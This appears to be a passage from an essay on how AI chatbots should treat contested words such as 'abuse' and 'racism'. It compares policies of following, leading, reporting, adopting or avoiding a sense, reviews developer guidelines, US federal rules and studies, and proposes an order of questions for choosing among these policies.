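*Following* has the advantage that people understand the answer. If four in five speakers take "abuse" to mean violence, a chatbot that uses the word the same way won't make anyone think a man has hit his wife when he hasn't. The company also keeps its own moral views out of the language, and for most words nobody would want anything else. But the woman gets the answer that her marriage isn't abusive, and an assistant that follows the majority may stall a reform that was gaining support.

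*Leading* helps the woman immediately. If the social worker's definition is better, a company that knows this and keeps the old one contributes in a small way to keeping her in her situation. But the power to move a word to a better sense would also let a developer move other words to worse ones. Leading can also mislead people who take "abuse" to mean violence, unless the chatbot explains how it is using the word. If it does explain, leading is much like reporting with a recommendation added.

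A chatbot that *reports* tells her that most people in her country use the word only for violence, that some who work with victims also use it for control of this kind, and that in the wider sense her marriage is abusive. She can then make up her own mind. This suits someone writing an essay better than someone who is afraid to go home. The company also has to decide which senses deserve a mention. If a ministry claims that only the destruction of printed books is censorship, a chatbot that presents this as one of two reasonable views makes the claim seem more credible than it is. Reporting also isn't neutral in effect, because it introduces the minority sense to people who had never heard of it.

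*Adopting* a fixed sense means using the definition supplied, as a competent court clerk does with a form that defines its terms. A user can also supply one, by saying "by abuse I mean hitting". But whoever fixes the sense gains power over the answer. An insurer could instruct its chatbot to count only injuries that a hospital has treated. And if the chatbot adopts each user's sense, a husband and wife can describe the same marriage and each get an answer that favors them.

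A chatbot that *avoids* the word follows Flanigan and Davis's plain-language recipe. It describes what her husband does, calls it seriously wrong and tells her where to get help. The facts are harder to dispute than the label, although "takes her pay" and "manages the money" can describe the same conduct. Avoiding the word works badly when she needs it, for instance to find out whether a helpline for abuse victims is meant for her.

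### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to think and behave. In it, Anthropic explains that when it uses an ethical term without specifying it further, it means the term to signify "whatever it normally does when used in that context". This tells Claude how to read the document, but doesn't tell it how to answer users. A model instructed to be "fair" should take the word in its ordinary sense and not delay every decision to define it.

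Anthropic counts debating what moral terms mean, and testing them against particular cases, as part of ordinary practice, so using a word "normally" need not mean using it as the majority does. The social worker who argues about what "abuse" means is taking part in that practice as much as the neighbours who disagree with her.

Anthropic's guidance on answering users leans towards reporting the competing senses of a contested word or avoiding the word. On political and social topics, Claude should by default give balanced information, represent several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and use neutral rather than politically loaded terms where possible. Companies that build products on Claude can change some of these defaults. One of Anthropic's reasons for these defaults is that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could have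 an outsized effect on society. Anthropic suggests that Claude imagine a thousand different people sending the same message and treat its reply as a policy towards all of them.

The guidance also allows Claude to use a word in a fixed sense. For example, Claude may explain what a tarot card means without discussing whether tarot works, because the context makes the framework clear.

Other parts of the document make it harder to use balance as a reason not to answer. Anthropic regards deliberately vague answers meant to avoid controversy as a breach of honesty. It also rules out creating false impressions through framing or selective emphasis. If the woman has asked whether she is being abused, a long survey of definitions might breach the first rule, and a bare "no" might breach the second. Anthropic leaves the model to weigh these considerations, and admits that its own approach to ethics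 is "not fully neutral across different ethical and philosophical positions".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how its models behave. The February 2025 release includes the rules "Assume an objective point of view" and "Present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum", according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the blogger thezvi. Both are user-level rules, so a user can ask for something else. Objectivity helps establish whether the husband takes the wages, but it doesn't settle whether to call this "abuse", since two objective observers could agree about everything he does and still use the word differently.

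Both companies have published tests of political bias. Anthropic's, from November 2025, uses 1,350 pairs of opposed requests, such as requests for essays defending and attacking the same policy, and checks whether the model handles both equally well. OpenAI's, from October 2025, uses about 500 prompts on 100 topics.

A model could do well on tests like these while using a contested word in only one sense. Suppose it writes two essays, one arguing that a housing policy is racist and one arguing that it isn't, and both assume that only people with bad motives can be racist. The essays might be equally well written, but the shared definition favors the second. An audit of meanings would check for this by giving the model several dozen borderline cases and comparing its verdicts with those of groups of speakers who disagree about how to use the word.

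### What the US government requires of the models it buys

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), issued that December, gives federal agencies instructions for carrying out the order. Vought directs the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency purchasing.

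The order sets two principles for language models that the government buys. The models must be truthful when a user wants facts or analysis, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. They must also be neutral and nonpartisan. Developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's outputs, unless the user has prompted those judgements or can readily find them.

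This exception seems to allow a model to use a revised sense only if it does so openly, which is close to what Queloz and Bieber want. The rule is less even-handed than it looks, because the word "intentionally" makes it restrict revised senses more than established ones. A developer who trains a model to use a revised sense does so intentionally, while a model can pick up the established sense from its training texts without anyone deciding that it should.

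In the order's opening section, Trump also takes a side on one contested word by listing "systemic racism", along with critical race theory and unconscious bias, among the concepts of an ideology he considers a threat to reliable AI. Vought leaves this list out when he restates the principles. A developer who wants federal contracts has to guess whether a model that fairly explains the structural sense of "racism" counts as neutral or as favouring a dogma.

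Agencies have to put the principles into every new contract for a language model, and can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. But vendors must provide only a few things:

- a policy on acceptable use
- a summary of how the model works
- guidance for users
- a way for users to report outputs that break the principles

An agency may also ask for the vendor's tests for bias, or for the instructions for how the model responds when information is open to interpretation. Hickok (2026) criticises the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

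The memo doesn't regulate what anyone outside the government uses, and it lapses in December 2027 unless the office extends it, so it falls far short of government control over moral concepts. But officials decide what counts as an ideological judgement, and citizens use words like "racism" to judge those officials. If a vendor finds it cheaper to sell everyone the model it adjusted for the government, those decisions will also affect people who never deal with a federal agency.

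### Removing bias as a way of changing concepts

Developers influence how models use socially important words even if they have no policy on definitions. Rudolph, Shech and Tamir argue in *Bias, Machine Learning, and Conceptual Engineering* that de-biasing models is a tool for conceptual engineering. They focus mostly on prototypes, the mental pictures that the image-search experiments tested. For example, someone who pictures nurses as women may mistake a male nurse for a doctor. People who accept that a husband can rape his wife may still picture rape as an attack by a stranger in a dark alley.

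Rudolph and colleagues use the example of nurses to show that removing bias can involve different kinds of decision. About 85% of nurses in the United States were women in 2017. If a model associates nurses with women 95% of the time, it is inaccurate, and correcting it to 85% requires only statistics. Reducing the figure below 85% requires a view about how people ought to think of nurses, and a developer who does this is leading. They think this could be appropriate, because so many nurses are women as a result of social conditions that could change. They add that even a true generalisation that doesn't depend on social conditions can lead to unfair treatment. For example, a coach might turn down a talented woman for a basketball team because women are shorter on average.

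Even a developer who only wants a model to follow existing usage may have to intervene, because models can amplify patterns in their training data. In one set of images, cooking was 33% more likely to involve women than men, and a model trained on these images increased the disparity to 68%.

Rudolph and colleagues don't think removing bias from a model counts as conceptual engineering under their definition, because conceptual engineering aims to change how people think, and making a model produce different text doesn't do this by itself. They accept that it could count under broader definitions, which include any effort to improve the devices we use to represent things.

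Their account of training also shows how a model can acquire a definition that nobody wrote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank a model's answers according to written rules. A second model learns to imitate their rankings, and the first model learns to produce answers that the second one scores highly. One rule forbids stereotypes and other harmful generalisations about groups, but the people ranking the answers have to decide which generalisations are harmful. A company that has never defined "racism" may therefore train a model whose use of the word reflects the judgements of the people it hired to rank answers.

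Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, are much less enthusiastic about training of this kind. They think that a model trained on a huge range of texts already reflects the complicated history of a value such as fairness, including the disagreements about it, and that later training to align the model with human values removes much of this variety and leaves the values of the people who did the training. They also argue that human feedback often favours the status quo. They conclude that under certain ethical frameworks, popular alignment methods are "limited at best and counterproductive at worst".

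This is a good objection to leading without telling anyone, and it gives some support to reporting, since a model that has kept the rival senses of "racism" can explain them. But it doesn't settle how to answer the woman without her wages. A model may have learned every sense of "abuse" and still have to give her one answer, and without further training, that answer may depend on how she phrases her question.

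Pock and colleagues also concede that society is unjust and that texts largely leave out oral cultures, and they regard this as a reason for alignment. They are more favourable to methods in which a model uses written principles to criticise and improve its own answers, as in Anthropic's early work on constitutions.

### Whether a model can keep to a definition

Adopting a fixed sense works only if the system can stick to it. In *Conceptual engineering using large language models*, Allen tested this in October 2023 with OpenAI's GPT-4, using three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", including Haslanger's. For each word, Allen took 50 examples and 50 non-examples from the volunteer-edited database Wikidata and gave GPT-4 a short description of each from Wikipedia. GPT-4 had to argue from the definition alone and then answer "positive" or "negative", choosing "negative" if it didn't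 have enough information.

The table shows how closely its answers agreed with Wikidata. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Word | Definition | Cohen's kappa | Errors in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planet | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 0.92 | 4 |
| Planet | Astronomers' draft of 16 August 2006 | 0.94 | 3 |
| Planet | Astronomers' final version of 24 August 2006 | 0.96 | 2 |
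| Woman | *Oxford English Dictionary* | 0.92 | 4 |
| Woman | Haslanger | 0.94 | 3 |
| Woman | Homosaurus, a vocabulary of LGBTQ+ terms | 0.96 | 2 |

Allen blames 12 of the 18 errors on the database, which had, for example, listed a brown dwarf as a planet.

Agreement with Wikidata is the wrong test for some of these definitions, although the figures look excellent. The astronomers' final definition requires a planet to orbit the Sun. Only eight known planets do, so most of the 50 examples almost certainly did not qualify, yet GPT-4 accepted 49 of them. Haslanger's definition requires subordination, which a short biography rarely mentions, yet GPT-4 accepted 48 of the 50 women.

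One of the two women GPT-4 rejected was Waltraud Klasnic, governor of the Austrian state of Styria from 1996 to 2005. GPT-4's stated reason was that her description didn't show whether she was oppressed because of her gender. Allen counts this as an error, and parts of the model's reasoning were confused. But given its instructions, this answer was arguably correct, and many of its 48 positive answers were not.

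GPT-4 may have assumed that nearly all women are subordinated, as Haslanger does. Or it may have read the new definition but kept using the ordinary concept, as Simion and Kelp expect people to do. The test can't distinguish these explanations. Newer models may well follow definitions better, but we should test this on cases where the definition and ordinary usage give different answers.

### Who can hold a developer to account

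Queloz and Bieber want any institution with power over concepts to stay within one domain, be open about its revisions and have accountable leaders. A general assistant isn't restricted to one domain, since the same system helps people with their homework, court forms and marriages. A developer could still limit its efforts to lead conceptual change to a specialised product, such as a tool for family lawyers.

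Developers do better on openness. Anthropic, for example, publishes its constitution, but it may also train its models on narrower guidelines that it doesn't publish widely. A rule about how to use the word "abuse" could easily be one of these.

Accountability is the hardest check to meet. Users can't vote a developer's managers out. They can switch to another assistant, but that doesn't help a carer who has never used a chatbot and whose neighbours have picked up a new sense of "abuse" from one. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, adds that constitution-based methods often use principles to correct a model's answers without using difficult cases to correct the principles. Brophy thinks this makes the methods less legitimate. Anthropic does plan to revise its constitution when more specific guidelines conflict with it, but Anthropic decides when and how.

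Some developers have asked the public how AI systems should behave. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans contributed 1,127 statements about how a chatbot should behave and cast 38,252 votes. Anthropic then trained a model on principles drawn from the results. This model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on the company's own principles, and did equally well in tests of language and mathematics.

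This gave the public real influence over one model, but it is less useful for deciding what contested words mean. The organisers looked for statements that people from different opinion groups supported. Nearly everyone might vote for "The AI should not be racist" while meaning different things by "racist". A statement that specified one of those meanings would be less likely to be included, because people disagree about what the word means.

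Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, asked 500 Americans what a chatbot should consider when responding to requests on deliberately divisive topics, such as a request for advice about abortion. 89% felt the process represented them well. In 2025, OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave, compared their views with the Model Spec, and made some changes.

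OpenAI writes that it wants more people to be able to "help shape" AI. Exercises like these let people make suggestions, but the company still decides which ones to use. Small groups may also have little influence. If one adult in fifty lives with a controlling partner, a random sample of 1,000 adults will include about twenty such people, and some of them will not feel free to speak. Developers could give people more say by setting up a permanent panel that includes those affected by a definition and has the power to veto changes to it.

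### "Racism" in three requests

In one sense, racism is individual prejudice, such as contempt for people because of their race, and the behaviour that comes from it. In another sense, it is a social structure in which laws, institutions and habits keep some racial groups below others, whatever anyone intends. Stokely Carmichael and Charles Hamilton introduced "institutional racism" as a new term in *Black Power* (1967). People dispute whether "racism" without the adjective also covers the structure.

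In 2020 Kennedy Mitchum, a recent graduate, complained to Merriam-Webster that people kept citing its definition to argue that racism was only prejudice. The editors thought their entry already covered racist social systems, but agreed to make this clearer.

Surveys show that many Americans recognise both problems. In 2016 the Pew Research Center asked which was the bigger problem for Black people, discrimination built into laws and institutions or discrimination based on individual prejudice. Among white adults, 70% chose individual prejudice and 19% chose laws and institutions. Among Black adults, the figures were 48% and 40%. When Pew asked Black adults in 2021 about "racism" instead of "discrimination", 52% said racism in laws was the bigger problem and 43% said racism by individuals.

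We can't infer from these answers what people mean by the word, since someone can think prejudice is the bigger problem and still call an unjust law racist. But the answers suggest that a developer who counts all Americans could find a different majority meaning from one who counts only Black Americans. For the three requests, we'll assume that most speakers use "racism" to mean individual prejudice.

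When a student asks what "racism" means, the chatbot should report both senses. Avoiding the word would not answer her question, and giving only one sense, whether by following or leading, would leave her unable to understand texts that use the other. If her course uses one of the senses, the chatbot can add which.

Suppose a voter asks whether her city's way of funding schools is racist. Each district keeps most of its own property tax, and schools in mostly Black districts have a third less to spend on each pupil. Nothing suggests that any official intended this. A chatbot that follows the majority in using the individual sense of "racist" says no, and one that leads with the structural sense says yes. Either answer alone leaves out things she would want to know, such as why homes in those districts are worth less and what a different system would cost. Some of these facts could change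 the verdict even in the individual sense, for instance if an earlier council drew the district boundaries to keep Black children out.

*An employee asks whether she can complain about racism under her company's rules.* The newest staff, nearly all of them from ethnic minorities, have to work all the night shifts. The company's handbook defines racism as treating a colleague worse because of their race. The rota treats people worse because they are new, so it probably doesn't break this rule, unless managers are using that as an excuse. A chatbot that used a broader, revised definition of racism would encourage her to make a complaint that is likely to fail. One that uses the handbook's definition can warn her of this and suggest looking for another rule, or for a law against practices that disadvantage one racial group without mentioning race. It should also tell her that the rota could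 still be racist in another sense.

| Policy | The student's definition | The school funding | The workplace complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | Individual prejudice | Not racist | Probably not racism, whatever the handbook says |
| Lead | A social structure | Racist | Racism, whatever the handbook says |
| Report | Both senses, and who uses them | Racist in one sense but not, on present evidence, in the other | Both senses, though only the handbook's counts for the complaint |
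| Adopt | Her course's sense, if it has one | No fixed sense, unless she gives one | Probably outside this rule, but another may apply |
| Avoid | No useful answer | The spending gap, its causes and possible remedies | How the rota works, but not whether the rule covers it |

### An order of questions for choosing

No single policy best answers all three requests. The order of questions below is this report's own synthesis, and none of the developers or philosophers above has proposed it as a rule.

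1. *Is the request about the word itself?* If so, the system should report the main senses and roughly who uses them.
2. *Has the user, a text or an institution fixed the sense?* If so, the system should usually adopt it, say where it comes from and explain what the answer leaves open. If the fixed sense would hide a danger from the user, as the insurer's definition of "abuse" might, the system should tell her that too.
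3. *Would the competing senses give different answers?* If someone shouts racial insults at a colleague and hits him, this is racism in the individual sense, and hardly anyone who uses the structural sense would deny it. The system can use the word without discussing definitions.
4. *Does the user need the word?* The voter may only need to know what the funding system does and whether it is fair. The system can describe this without the word and offer to explain how the answer depends on what "racist" means.
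5. *If she does need the word, what does she need it for?* The system should begin with the sense that matters most for her decision, and then mention the other.
6. *Would the developer publish the rule behind the answer, and keep to it if the other sense became the majority's?* If not, it should choose another rule.

The first two questions come early because they let the system rely on a choice someone else has made, or leave the choice to the user. The third lets it follow ordinary usage for most words. Under this order, a system may never steer people toward a revised sense without telling them, but a developer can argue publicly for one, and a system can say which sense it thinks is better if a user asks.

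When the woman whose husband takes her wages asks whether her marriage is abusive, nobody has specified which sense of the word to use, and the established and revised senses give different answers. She needs to know whether the word applies so that she can tell whether the helpline is for her. The chatbot should therefore first tell her that what her husband does is seriously wrong and that some people who work with victims call it abuse. If the helpline takes calls about this kind of control, the chatbot should give her the number. It should then warn her that most people in her country use "abuse" only for violence. If she calls the police, she should say that he takes her wages and reads her messages, because an officer who hears only "abuse" may ask where he hit her.
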